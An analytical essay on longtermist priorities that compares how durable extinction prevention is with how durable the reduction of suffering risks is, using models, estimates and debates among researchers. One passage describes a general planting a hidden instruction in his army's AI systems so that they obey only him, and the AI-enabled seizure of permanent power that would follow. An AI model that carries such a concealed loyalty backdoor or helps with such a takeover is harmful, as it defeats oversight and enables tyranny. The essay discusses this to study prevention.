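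The danger could also continue indefinitely. If rival powers settled different star systems, distance might protect them from invasion but not from this kind of threat, because a threatener can create suffering on its own territory. Distance would also make it harder to check a rival's goals. A surrogate goal would then have to last through many generations of AI systems, or each generation would have to adopt it again.

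### If AI systems would adopt it anyway

AIs might well adopt this protection themselves, since an AI that cares about its original goals benefits from deflecting threats against them. In April 2026, DiGiovanni set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for this work in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* and agreed that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. The protection would then last, because an AI that lost it would have a reason to restore it. But, as with values that would have spread anyway, early work would add only the years of protection before AIs adopted it themselves. Those years could still matter if the first powerful AIs are bad at bargaining.

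DiGiovanni thinks a stronger reason for early work is that AIs or their developers might accidentally rule the feature out. For example, two AIs might each bind their successors to demand 60% of the same resource before either sees what the other has done. Or developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. That sounds prudent, but if a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

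Preventing AIs from permanently ruling out surrogate goals can have a much longer-lasting effect than introducing those goals early. Suppose 90% of powerful AIs would adopt them anyway and the other 10% would permanently rule them out. A project that halves the second group raises adoption by only five percentage points, but the AIs it helps would otherwise never have had the protection. The project only has to keep the option open until the AIs are capable of choosing it, not preserve a surrogate goal for centuries.

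Even then, an AI might refuse because it expects rivals to make larger demands once failed bargaining becomes less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore asks when an AI can show that its demands are no higher than they would have been without the agreement. Rivals could also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI that adopts one afterwards may already have made demands that its rivals refuse to accept.

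## Preventing a permanent regime of cruelty

Surrogate goals don't help against a ruler who makes people suffer because he enjoys it. Suppose a sadistic general hides an instruction in the AI systems that run his country's army, so that on a certain day they will obey only him. His country leads the world in AI, so he could then conquer everyone else and rule forever. An auditor finds the instruction and deletes it, and the general goes to prison.

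If nobody could have removed the general once he had won, the chance of leaving the bad state (*b*) would have been zero, as it is for extinction. The benefit of the auditor's work therefore lasts until a similar regime takes over, even though people may keep changing their minds and adopt many bad values in the meantime. She doesn't have to persuade anyone to care about suffering or write a law that lasts a million years. The objection that values drift therefore doesn't apply to this kind of work, provided that such a regime really would be permanent.

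### How a dictatorship could become permanent

No totalitarian regime has yet come close to being permanent. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, and the Soviet Union lasted about seven decades. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of such regimes to foreign enemies, domestic resistance and succession problems. Domestic resistance has been least successful against the worst regimes. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out, Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

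The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He thinks their survival depends mainly on succession. A regime needs heirs who believe in it, but while free countries exist it also has to expose those heirs to outside influences, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government wouldn't have this problem. In later estimates quoted by 80,000 Hours, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. The figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left.

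The technology that could preserve a ban on cruelty for millions of years could preserve a tyranny just as well. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and no heir or officer would ever have turned against him. A later ruler could also design his subjects to be loyal, which would make surveillance unnecessary. (Subjects like that might be perfectly content, so the suffering would come from what the ruler did to his enemies or to minds he created for the purpose.)

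Foreign enemies would remain, but MacAskill expects AI to speed up growth so much that a small lead could soon become a decisive one. Leaders wouldn't need unusual ambitions to start entrenching their power. Surveillance would help them stop rivals as well as terrorists with new bioweapons, and a leader who might live indefinitely has far more to lose by stepping down.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% risk of permanent rule over the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The last figure is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three figures, and if the chance of success were 50%, the total would be 3%.

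*Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be*, by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that no biologically reproducing species could stay in one social condition permanently, because the oppressed would have to go tens of thousands of generations without evolving a greater ability to resist. This objection is reasonable for a regime of ordinary humans, but it is much weaker if the rulers design their subjects and do not themselves reproduce. It also allows for a very long tyranny, since ten thousand human generations take about 250,000 years, fifty times the length of recorded history.

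### Who would be in charge

A permanent dictatorship wouldn't necessarily be an s-risk. Truly sadistic people are rare, and a selfish ruler with a galaxy's resources could indulge himself without hurting anyone. The worry is that people who win absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic.

MacAskill thinks that future global dictators are more likely than most people to have the "dark tetrad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives reasons why such people might gain power. Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with power, and their traits may also help them to get it. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer he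 watched the film again and again. With advanced technology and nobody left to restrain him, a ruler like Hitler could cause far more suffering than any past dictator.

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues more generally that we should expect someone who has seized power to have much worse values than average, because most decent people wouldn't have tried. To use invented numbers, if one in a hundred of the people with a chance to seize power were a sadist, and sadists were twenty times as likely as the others to take the chance, sadists would lead about 17% of the attempts.

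The historical evidence for all this is limited. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the great atrocities better than the leaders' personalities. Historians may also notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak".

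A ruler might also be cruel out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in six countries that asked people whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed and also said, in separate questions, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% gave all three answers.

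These alarming figures are probably a poor guide to what people would do. The questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and many people answered inconsistently. The analysis kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents. Fanatical governments are also weak at present. The three clearest cases, in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, control about 0.5% of the world's economic output, and dogmatism tends to slow science and drive away allies. Still, the survey suggests that a movement wanting to punish people forever could find supporters who aren't sadists.

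### Whether a dictator would relent

MacAskill concedes that a global dictatorship might leave the future open, since the dictator could later give up power or think hard about his values and change them. If that were likely, *b* would be well above zero and the comparison with extinction would fail.

Some autocrats have turned out better than the systems they came from. Althaus and Baumann mention Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited Franco's dictatorship, and Mikhail Gorbachev. But each man took over after an older ruler had died, so their examples show the effects of succession, which an immortal dictator would end.

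MacAskill also doubts that a dictator would reflect much. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against people who disagree, and a dictator can avoid them. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi's summary of their 2026 paper, adds that a dictator might learn what is good and not care.

Help from a superintelligent AI might not change this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* imagines a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. He obtains an AI that tries to do what he would want if he knew more and had reflected longer. To improve him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and an AI that cared about his interests might prefer to spare him that. If the AI helped him become more like the person he wishes he were, he might become more devout and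 less willing to question anything.

None of this shows that *b* is exactly zero. But nobody knows how often cruel dictators would relent, and the average length of their rule depends mostly on the ones least likely to relent. If half of all such dictators have a 10% chance per century of relenting and the other half have a 0.01% chance, the first group lasts ten centuries on average and the second ten thousand. The overall average is then about five thousand centuries. To weaken the argument much, one would therefore have to show that nearly all dictators, not just most, would relent fairly soon.

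### How survival raises the risk

Work that keeps humanity alive also gives a permanent regime of cruelty more time to arise, because such a regime needs people to rule. A three-state model with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. In each period, an ordinary world has a 20*c* chance of going extinct and a *c* chance of entering a suffering state, where *c* is small. Both outcomes are permanent. Work to prevent extinction halves the first chance, and work on suffering risks halves the second.

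In the model, the world cannot stay ordinary forever, so it eventually ends up in one of the two absorbing states. The probability of each depends only on the ratio of the two risks. With no work to reduce either risk, the probability of ending up in the suffering state is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

| Work | Risk of extinction per period | Risk of suffering state per period | Eventual chance of suffering state if the work's effect lasts forever | Change in that chance if the effect lasts one period |
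|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20*c* | *c* | 4.8% | none |
| Against extinction | 10*c* | *c* | 9.1% | +0.48*c* |
| Against the suffering state | 20*c* | 0.5*c* | 2.4% | −0.48*c* |

The fourth column depends on the very strong, unstated assumption that a policy chosen at the start keeps working in every later period, however many there are. Under that assumption, extinction work nearly doubles the chance of the worst outcome, while work on suffering risks halves it. If a period is a century and *c* is 0.1%, extinction work that is effective for only one century raises the eventual chance by about 0.05 percentage points, and suffering work lowers it by about the same amount. That is about a ninetieth of the permanent effect for extinction work and about a fiftieth for suffering work.

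The two changes in the last column are the same size. Extinction work prevents a 10*c* chance of extinction in that period, and one in 21 of the worlds it saves later enters the suffering state. Work on suffering risks prevents a 0.5*c* chance of the suffering state, and 20 in 21 of the worlds it saves never enter it later. Multiplying the chance by the fraction of worlds gives 0.48*c* in both cases.

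This also reverses the usual contrast between the two kinds of work. About 95% of the worlds that one period of extinction work saves go extinct later anyway, while only about 5% of the worlds that escape the suffering state fall into it later. Survival has to be maintained against every later danger, whereas preventing a cruel regime only requires the world to end in some other outcome. These figures depend on the assumption that extinction is twenty times as likely as the suffering state, but in models like this generally, the less likely a catastrophe is relative to the other ways things could end, the more likely it is that preventing it once will prevent it for good.

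The model's most pessimistic assumption is that there is no good ending. If the world also has a chance of 20*c* per period of reaching permanent safety, the eventual chance of the suffering state is 2.4% without extinction work, and rises only to 3.2% if that work halves the risk of extinction forever. The chance of permanent safety rises from 49% to 65%, an increase 20 times as large.

Whether that exchange is good depends on one's values. Ignoring what happens before the world settles, work to prevent extinction does good on balance if the suffering state is less than twenty times as bad as the safe future is good. *Against Maxipok* notes that there may be a limit to how good a future can be but almost certainly none to how bad it can be, and that, if so, preventing extinction could generally make the future worse. But very bad futures would also have to be likely enough, and nobody has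 a reliable estimate of how likely they are.

Real projects can also affect both risks. Stronger democratic institutions, for example, might make both a nuclear war and a coup less likely. In the version with a safe ending, suppose a programme permanently halves extinction risk. If it also cuts the risk of entering the suffering state by a quarter, the overall chance of ending up in that state stays the same. If it cuts that risk by more than a quarter, both extinction and the suffering state become less likely.

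Other projects might increase the danger. Caplan worries that fear of pandemics or AI will lead governments to adopt surveillance that a totalitarian movement could later take over. *Against Maxipok* gives a milder example, in which a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but lock in authoritarian rule that makes the whole future 5% less valuable. The future's expected value would then be 95% of its potential, compared with 99% if the world accepted the risk.

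### Keeping the danger from coming back

The auditor stopped one general, but someone else could succeed later. The case for her work therefore depends on its own "time of perils" assumption, that permanent tyranny is a serious danger now but won't be later.

There is some reason to expect this, because power may be easiest to seize while AI is developing quickly and a lead of a few months could be decisive. Afterwards, many groups might hold territory that nobody can conquer, or AI systems might enforce a constitution that stops anyone from taking total control. The second possibility still requires a safeguard that lasts. But that is a modest requirement, because people who disagree about almost everything else, including whether digital minds can suffer, can all want to avoid living under someone else's dictatorship.

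Without such an ending, prevention has to be maintained. Althaus and Baumann would like psychologists to develop tests for malevolent traits that even clever liars can't beat, so that voters and companies could screen candidates for powerful positions. Current tests are mostly questionnaires and interviews, which such liars can easily manipulate. A better test would help only while institutions used it and people trusted it, and a government could abuse it by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

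Screening might have a more lasting effect at a turning point. If engineers learn to copy human brains onto computers, the first people they copy could have enormous influence, so Althaus and Baumann think it would be especially important to keep sadists out of that group. They add that competition might bring malevolence back even if none of the first copies had it. The effect of screening would then fade, as the effect of an advocacy campaign might, unless the first copies used their influence to prevent that.

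A regime that controls only part of the future is harder to rule out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics who controlled even 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering, and that other powers might be unable or unwilling to stop them. If territory is easy to defend, such a regime could be as permanent as a global one. Preventing every such regime also gets harder as the number of independent societies grows. If a thousand independent settlements each had a 0.1% chance of ending up under permanent cruel rule, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Dividing power to protect humanity from a single dictator could therefore make smaller permanent tyrannies more likely.

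### Which suffering risks are permanent

A dictatorship is permanent only if the dictator keeps defeating challengers, but some s-risks could last without anyone's effort. If people spread wild animals to thousands of planets and then died out or lost interest, the animals would go on starving and eating one another for as long as those planets stayed habitable. This is perhaps the closest parallel to extinction. With no rulers who could be overthrown or change their minds, the exit rate is close to zero unless somebody goes back to intervene.

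The neglect of farmed animals and digital minds is different, because cheaper substitutes or wider moral concern could end it. If it has a 10% chance per century of ending, preventing it avoids at most a thousand years of neglect on average.

A lock-in could still make neglect permanent. 80,000 Hours describes a "digital totalitarianism" in which a state denies rights to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and uses them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. Its rulers would only have to be indifferent to that suffering and impossible to remove, and indifferent people are much more common than cruel ones.

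A reversible s-risk can also be worse than a permanent one. A dictator who torments a million people at a time for a million years causes a trillion person-years of suffering. If a trillion digital minds suffer from neglect for a thousand years before people end it, the total is a thousand times as large.

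## What the difference does to the expected value of early work

Most early work on reducing suffering risks tries to shape laws, norms and design features, which can fade. Its value relative to work on preventing extinction therefore depends on how much sooner its effects end, and on how much that matters given the other differences between the two kinds of work.

### How long each benefit lasts

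Suppose a law protects digital minds, and the difference it makes shrinks by 1% per century, either because countries repeal it or because they would have passed it later anyway. This is a generous assumption, since the close referendums in US states lost about 60% of their effect in a century.

The law also stops mattering if humanity dies out, so extinction risk limits both kinds of benefit. If that risk is 0.1% per century, preventing an extinction today gains 1,000 centuries on average. The law's expected effect shrinks by about 1.1% per century, because humanity has a 0.999 chance of surviving each century and 99% of the law's effect then remains (0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.989). The total is equivalent to about 91 centuries of the law's full initial effect.

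| Extinction risk per century | Survival lasts (centuries) | The law's effect lasts (centuries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The ratio is roughly 1 plus the erosion rate divided by the extinction risk. At a risk of 10%, humanity will probably die out before the law has lost much of its effect, so the law's fragility hardly matters. It matters a great deal at a risk of 0.01%. The gap is largest when the time of perils hypothesis is true and the danger has passed, and the astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on the same condition. Someone who doubts that hypothesis, as Thorstad does, should place less value on preventing extinction and expect little difference in how long the effects of the two kinds of work last.

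The gap widens further if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If settling space makes each century's value grow with the cube of time, total value grows with roughly the fourth power of the duration. An elevenfold difference in duration then becomes about a 15,000-fold difference in total value.

### Events that cancel an action's effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how durable an effect must be to outweigh the good that people could do in the near future. In his model, as in the two-state model, an effect can end in two ways. An action might help civilisation survive a pandemic, but civilisation might then destroy itself in a war. Or civilisation might die out without the action, and another species or aliens might build a new one. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events".

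If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). This *r* is the sum of the two exit rates, *a* + *b*. The value of the action is then:

*p* × the sum over all future years of (value at stake in year *t* × e^(−*rt*))

Here *p* is how much the action changes the chance of starting in the better state. In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on health programmes in poor countries or on research into pandemics that might end civilisation. He assumes the health programmes would gain 10,000 years of healthy life.

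He wanted a value of *p* that almost nobody would consider too high. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, and multiplying the two figures gives a *p* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version of the model, people begin settling the stars in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people living around each star. In the other, they stay on Earth for up to 500 million years, with total welfare about the same as today's.

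| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Value of pandemic research if humanity settles space (health programmes = 1) | Value if it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

Pandemic research has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year (1.3% per century) when humanity settles space, and below about 0.000000012 per year (about one in 800,000 per century) when it doesn't. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but not obviously true, and the second extremely demanding. Both thresholds depend on his very low *p*. If a million dollars reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and Earth's future were a hundred times as valuable per year as he assumes, the threshold if humanity stays on Earth would rise to 0.006 per year, or about 45% per century.

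He concludes that longtermism probably survives the challenge, but that the case for it may depend heavily on space settlement. He suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because nullifying events will probably have cancelled most effects by then. He expects work to prevent extinction to do better than efforts to reform institutions or change values, because it seems easier for later people to undo the effects of those efforts, or to achieve them anyway if the first attempt fails.

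The law for digital minds shows how much this last point could matter. Suppose passing it were as valuable as preserving civilisation, and a million dollars changed the chance of each by the same amount. If extinction risk were 0.1% per century and civilisation settled space, work to prevent extinction would be worth 33,000 times as much as the health programmes. Work on the law would be worth 2.3 times as much as the health programmes if the law eroded by 1% per century, but only about a fifth as much if it eroded by 2%.

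But Tarsney doesn't estimate *r* for any institution, and he presents the ranking as an intuition. He gave a reason for it in an earlier talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (2019). If he carved his initials into a rock in an empty field, they might last a thousand years, but only because nobody would care enough to remove them. People have reasons to change whatever is important and within human control, so the effects most worth having are often hard to preserve. For example, some people would certainly oppose a law that stops companies from exploiting trillions of digital workers.

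### Not knowing how fast an effect erodes

Nobody knows how quickly a law that doesn't exist yet would erode. Using the average of the plausible erosion rates would greatly understate how long we should expect the law's effect to last. The same problem arises when estimating how long a dictator who might relent would stay in power.

Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per century. The effect would last an average of 10 centuries at 10% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so its expected duration is 505 centuries. At the average rate of 5.05%, it would last only about 20 centuries. The expected duration is longer because lowering the rate adds more time than raising it by the same amount removes.

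How long the effect lasts is also evidence about which rate is correct. Suppose the law would be lost all at once rather than fade gradually. If it still made a difference after 5,000 years, the lower rate would almost certainly be the true one, because the law has a 95% chance of lasting that long at the lower rate and a 0.5% chance at the higher. The expected rate of loss therefore falls the longer the effect has lasted, even though the true rate stays the same. Tarsney makes the same point about his nullifying events.

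This uncertainty can substantially narrow the gap between the law and survival. With an extinction risk of 0.1% per century, survival lasts 1,000 centuries. At the average erosion rate, the law's effect lasts 19 centuries, so survival lasts about fifty times as long. If the two erosion rates are equally likely, the law's effect lasts 255 centuries on average, and survival lasts only about four times as long. Uncertainty about extinction risk raises the expected duration of survival in the same way, so uncertainty favours whichever effect has a better chance of lasting extremely long, which isn't always the safeguard.

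This estimate is weak because almost all of the 505 centuries come from the lower rate. If that rate had a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the expected duration would be about 20 centuries. The calculation also doesn't rule out adding a 1% chance that the erosion rate is one in a million, which alone would contribute 10,000 centuries. Thorstad's complaint about unlikely scenarios with enormous stakes applies here too.

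Tarsney's results depend on such scenarios. He calls *r* the most important number in his model and the hardest to estimate. To allow for this uncertainty, he assumes at least a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, at least a one in a thousand chance that *r* is no higher than one in a million per year. Those two assumptions alone make pandemic research worth 47 times as much as the health programmes, even though the chance of both conditions holding may be only one in a million and *p* is still tiny. Most of the advantage could depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He thinks this should make people "slightly uneasy", and leaves open whether they should ignore such small probabilities. Ignoring them weakens the case for both kinds of work for anyone who doesn't consider a long-lasting future or a lock-in reasonably likely.

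### When a lasting effect is a bad one

Persistence multiplies harm as well as good. The law could harm digital minds, for example if its drafters misunderstood which programs can suffer. If it has a 60% chance of helping them and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. If the chance of harm is 55%, each additional century the law lasts lowers its expected value.

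Some impermanence can therefore be useful. Suppose people would keep a good law for 100 centuries on average but notice and repeal a harmful one after 20. If the law is equally likely to be good or harmful, passing it gives an expected net gain of 40 centuries of benefit. If a lock-in makes the law permanent either way, the expected gain falls to zero.

The case for preventing extinction has the same problem. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years from now. He includes preventing human extinction, because he thinks nobody can know whether extinction would do more harm than good over that time.

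Tarsney considers a milder version of this worry. A civilisation might last for millions of years without staying good, because its institutions repeatedly change between good and bad. He doubts that the good and bad periods would almost exactly cancel out, since that would be an improbable coincidence. This is a good reply to the claim that survival is worth nothing, but it doesn't show whether the bad periods would outweigh the good ones. For someone who gives extra weight to suffering, even much shorter bad periods could outweigh the good ones.

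### The dispute since 2025

Longtermists disagree mostly about whether anything except extinction could last. In March 2025, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raised this with MacAskill in a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Mogensen drew the usual contrast between extinction, which is permanent, and values, which can fade over time, and asked whether the case for improving the future depends crucially on significant confidence that a lock-in will happen soon.

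MacAskill replied that he thinks a lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. It could happen through institutions that AI enforces, or through the settlement of star systems that nobody can conquer. He added that early events can matter a lot without being lock-ins themselves, but mostly by changing how a later lock-in turns out. He thus accepted most of what Mogensen had suggested. Mogensen answered that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought much about it and a lot might depend on the definition.

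The expected value of early work depends on definitions, including that of extinction. MacAskill meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI and any species that might later evolve. Elsewhere in Tremlett's debate, he put the chance of passing the point of no return for extinction in this sense by 2100 at 1–5%. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the key danger, because he thought it reasonably plausible that no other species would develop a technological culture like ours. If Mogensen is right, Forethought's discount for possible replacements is too large and extinction work is more valuable.

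In its January 2026 paper, Forethought says that a lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. It also argues that "persistence skepticism", the view that only extinction has lasting effects, would remove the long-term reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority, because a civilisation run by AI would count as a survivor. (Tarsney uses the same term more broadly, for doubts about the durability of any effect, including survival.)

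Forethought offers more support for its prediction that space settlements would last than for most of its other predictions. Attackers would have to hit targets light years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If this is correct, the first settlers' laws could last as long as their territory, but the laws might not be good and the settlers might not keep them.

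In May 2026, Hutchinson argued for treating extinction as special. She says the effects of most actions disappear, often within years, and she has a strong intuition that the distant future is extremely hard to influence. She accepts that AI might make dictators immortal, but notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power and that advanced AI would bring a lot of new technology at once. She also suspects that longtermists have turned their attention to the concentration of power partly for social reasons. For example, American politics has become more divided, and a power grab seems plausible to more people than extinction does.

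Hutchinson isn't sure she is right, though, because superintelligence would change the world so much that intuitions about what lasts may no longer apply. She also thinks it is easy to treat a small chance of lock-in as zero, and to treat the lasting effect of preventing extinction as certain when it isn't. She ends up somewhat more inclined than before to prioritize risks other than extinction.

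In a comment on her post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of its civilisation. The second figure is lower if the effect also has to be predictable, but he thought it would still be higher than the first.

These figures are less decisive than they look. In the 2025 debate, MacAskill gave 1–5% for an event very similar to the first one, so either he changed his mind within 14 months or his estimates are rough. The second event is also much broader than the first and may change the value of the future much less. If the first has a 1% chance of destroying all future value, the expected loss is 1% of that value. If the second has a 50% chance of changing future value by a tenth, the expected change is 5%, but if it changes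 value by only a hundredth, the expected change is 0.5%. And most events that change the value of the future won't create or prevent astronomical suffering, so only an unknown part of the 50% is relevant to suffering risks.

Ben Millwood, another commenter, questioned whether survival alone could become secure. People who expect the time of perils to end often expect space settlement to end it. If settlements are too far apart for one disaster to reach them all, the distance might also protect their ideas and social structures. Millwood granted that someone could reasonably expect only survival to become secure.

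His point changes the comparison of durations, which depends on the ratio of erosion risk to extinction risk. If settlement lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.1% per century but leaves the law's erosion risk at 1%, survival goes from lasting twice as long as the law's effect to lasting 11 times as long. If erosion risk also falls to 0.1%, survival still lasts only twice as long. Extinction work therefore keeps a large advantage in duration only if extinction risk becomes low while the risk of erosion stays much higher.

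Hutchinson doubts that the first voyages would determine much, because later, faster spacecraft might overtake them. That would delay lock-in and give laws more time to erode. It could also delay the safety that space settlement is supposed to provide, so it doesn't clearly favor prioritizing extinction prevention.

A third commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected that even a change that is locked in forever might have happened without anyone's extra effort. He thinks that if the European Union permanently banned battery cages for hens, spending $10,000 less on the campaign would make no expected difference to the number of caged hens a million years from now, because the campaign probably brings the ban forward by only 3 to 10 years. He asks why supposedly longtermist projects should be any different.

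One answer is that a few years' difference in timing can matter permanently if something irreversible happens in those years. If extra funding brings a vaccine forward by five years, it prevents extinction only if the pandemic arrives in those five years. Bringing a law for digital minds forward by five years likewise has a permanent effect only if a lock-in arrives in that time and preserves whichever rules are in force. If a single lock-in is equally likely to come at any time in the next century, the chance of that is at most 5%. Grilo's objection therefore lowers the expected value of both kinds of work, but it doesn't show that either has no lasting effect.

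### Estimates that would make the two kinds of work comparable

The two kinds of work differ in more than duration. One also has to know how much the same money changes the chance of each outcome, and how much is at stake in each century that the effect lasts. Work on the law is worth at least as much as extinction work if:

(change in probability × stakes) for the law ÷ (change in probability × stakes) for survival ≥ duration of survival ÷ duration of the law's effect

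The right-hand side is the advantage the law needs to make up for its shorter duration. If value grows over time, later centuries need more weight in the durations.

| Extinction risk per century | Erosion of the law's effect per century | Advantage needed if every century has equal value | If value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11 | 15,000 |
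| 0.1% | 10% or 0.1%, equally likely | 3.9 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 1%, with a 20% chance that a lock-in soon makes the effect permanent | 3.7 | 5 |

When value grows, ordinary erosion hardly affects the advantage needed in the last row. Even if the law lost 60% of its effect per century whenever no lock-in preserved it, the advantage needed would still be about 5, which is 1 divided by the 20% chance of permanence. For a growing civilisation, the estimate that matters most is therefore the chance that a lock-in preserves the difference the law makes. As with the ban enforced by AI, this is lower than the chance that a lock-in happens at all.

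High enough stakes and a large enough change in probability can make up for a low chance of permanence. Tarsney cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, or one in ten million per million dollars. If the law would prevent suffering equal to a tenth of civilisation's value and has a 20% chance of permanence, then for a growing civilisation, a million dollars would have to change the chance of the law 50 times as much as the chance of extinction to have the same expected value. If each dollar achieves the same amount, a billion-dollar campaign would have to make the law half a percentage point more likely, which seems achievable. But if the law would prevent suffering equal to only a hundredth of civilisation's value and the chance of permanence is 1%, the same campaign would have to make the law about 100 percentage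 points more likely, which is practically impossible.

The estimate also depends on how neglected each problem is. In his comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill guessed that ten to a hundred times as much money and labour goes into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend, and the two problems otherwise respond equally well to money, an extra dollar achieves ten to a hundred times as much in the smaller field. This would raise the estimated value of work by the auditor who looks for hidden loyalties in military AI. If the regime she prevents would have been permanent, the benefits of her work already last nearly as long as those of preventing extinction.

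Tomasik's point that governments will pay for extinction work anyway also applies here. MacAskill argued in Tremlett's debate that, at the US government's figure of about $10 million per life saved, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but does expect spending to rise as the dangers become more obvious. He sees very little similar demand for work on questions such as the best use of resources outside the solar system. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for small safety decisions could be used to estimate what people would pay to avoid extinction.

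An economic model also starts from what governments spend. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a review of the model, policymakers who care only about the near future divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of near-term lives. A philanthropist with a small budget who cares about the long run should then look for risks that do much more damage later than now. The model scores each risk by dividing the proportion of lives lost in the long run by the proportion lost in the short run. Extinction scores exactly 1, because all lives are lost in both periods.

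If the same method could measure suffering, a regime that harmed 1% of people now but ruined half of the future would score 50. Governments don't spend that consistently, and they might fear such a regime for other reasons. Still, the example shows why the suffering risks most worth working on may be those that look fairly harmless at first.

### Which moral views need the comparison

Comparing the two durations matters most to people who think survival is good on balance and also want to prevent immense suffering, and the result depends on the estimates above. Tyler John, a grantmaker and AI researcher who took part in the 2025 debate, roughly belongs to this group. He tends to give suffering risks low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of how our descendants use their energy. But he is less sure about the extremes, because a universe designed for maximum pleasure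 doesn't appeal to him much and one designed for maximum suffering sounds awful. The more someone shares that reaction, the worse they will consider the outcomes that suffering work tries to prevent. The effects of that work then don't have to last as long to match the value of preventing extinction.

Other people believe that creating happy lives does no good in itself, but that preventing miserable ones does. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher in the same debate, holds a view of this kind. He thinks preventing extinction benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, but that the absence of later generations is no loss, so the thousand centuries of survival in the table add little to the value of extinction work. But if humanity survives, astronomically many descendants could suffer, so each additional century of a law's effect could prevent a great deal of suffering.

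MacAskill objected that almost anything people do now changes who will exist later, so St Jules wouldn't be benefiting particular future people either. St Jules replied that he doesn't need to, because on his view a future with fewer miserable lives can still be better, whoever would have lived them.

For someone who cares only about suffering, the longer-lasting effects of preventing extinction don't count in its favor, because survival may have no positive value. Persistence then matters only for choosing among ways to reduce suffering, such as a campaign for digital minds or work to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

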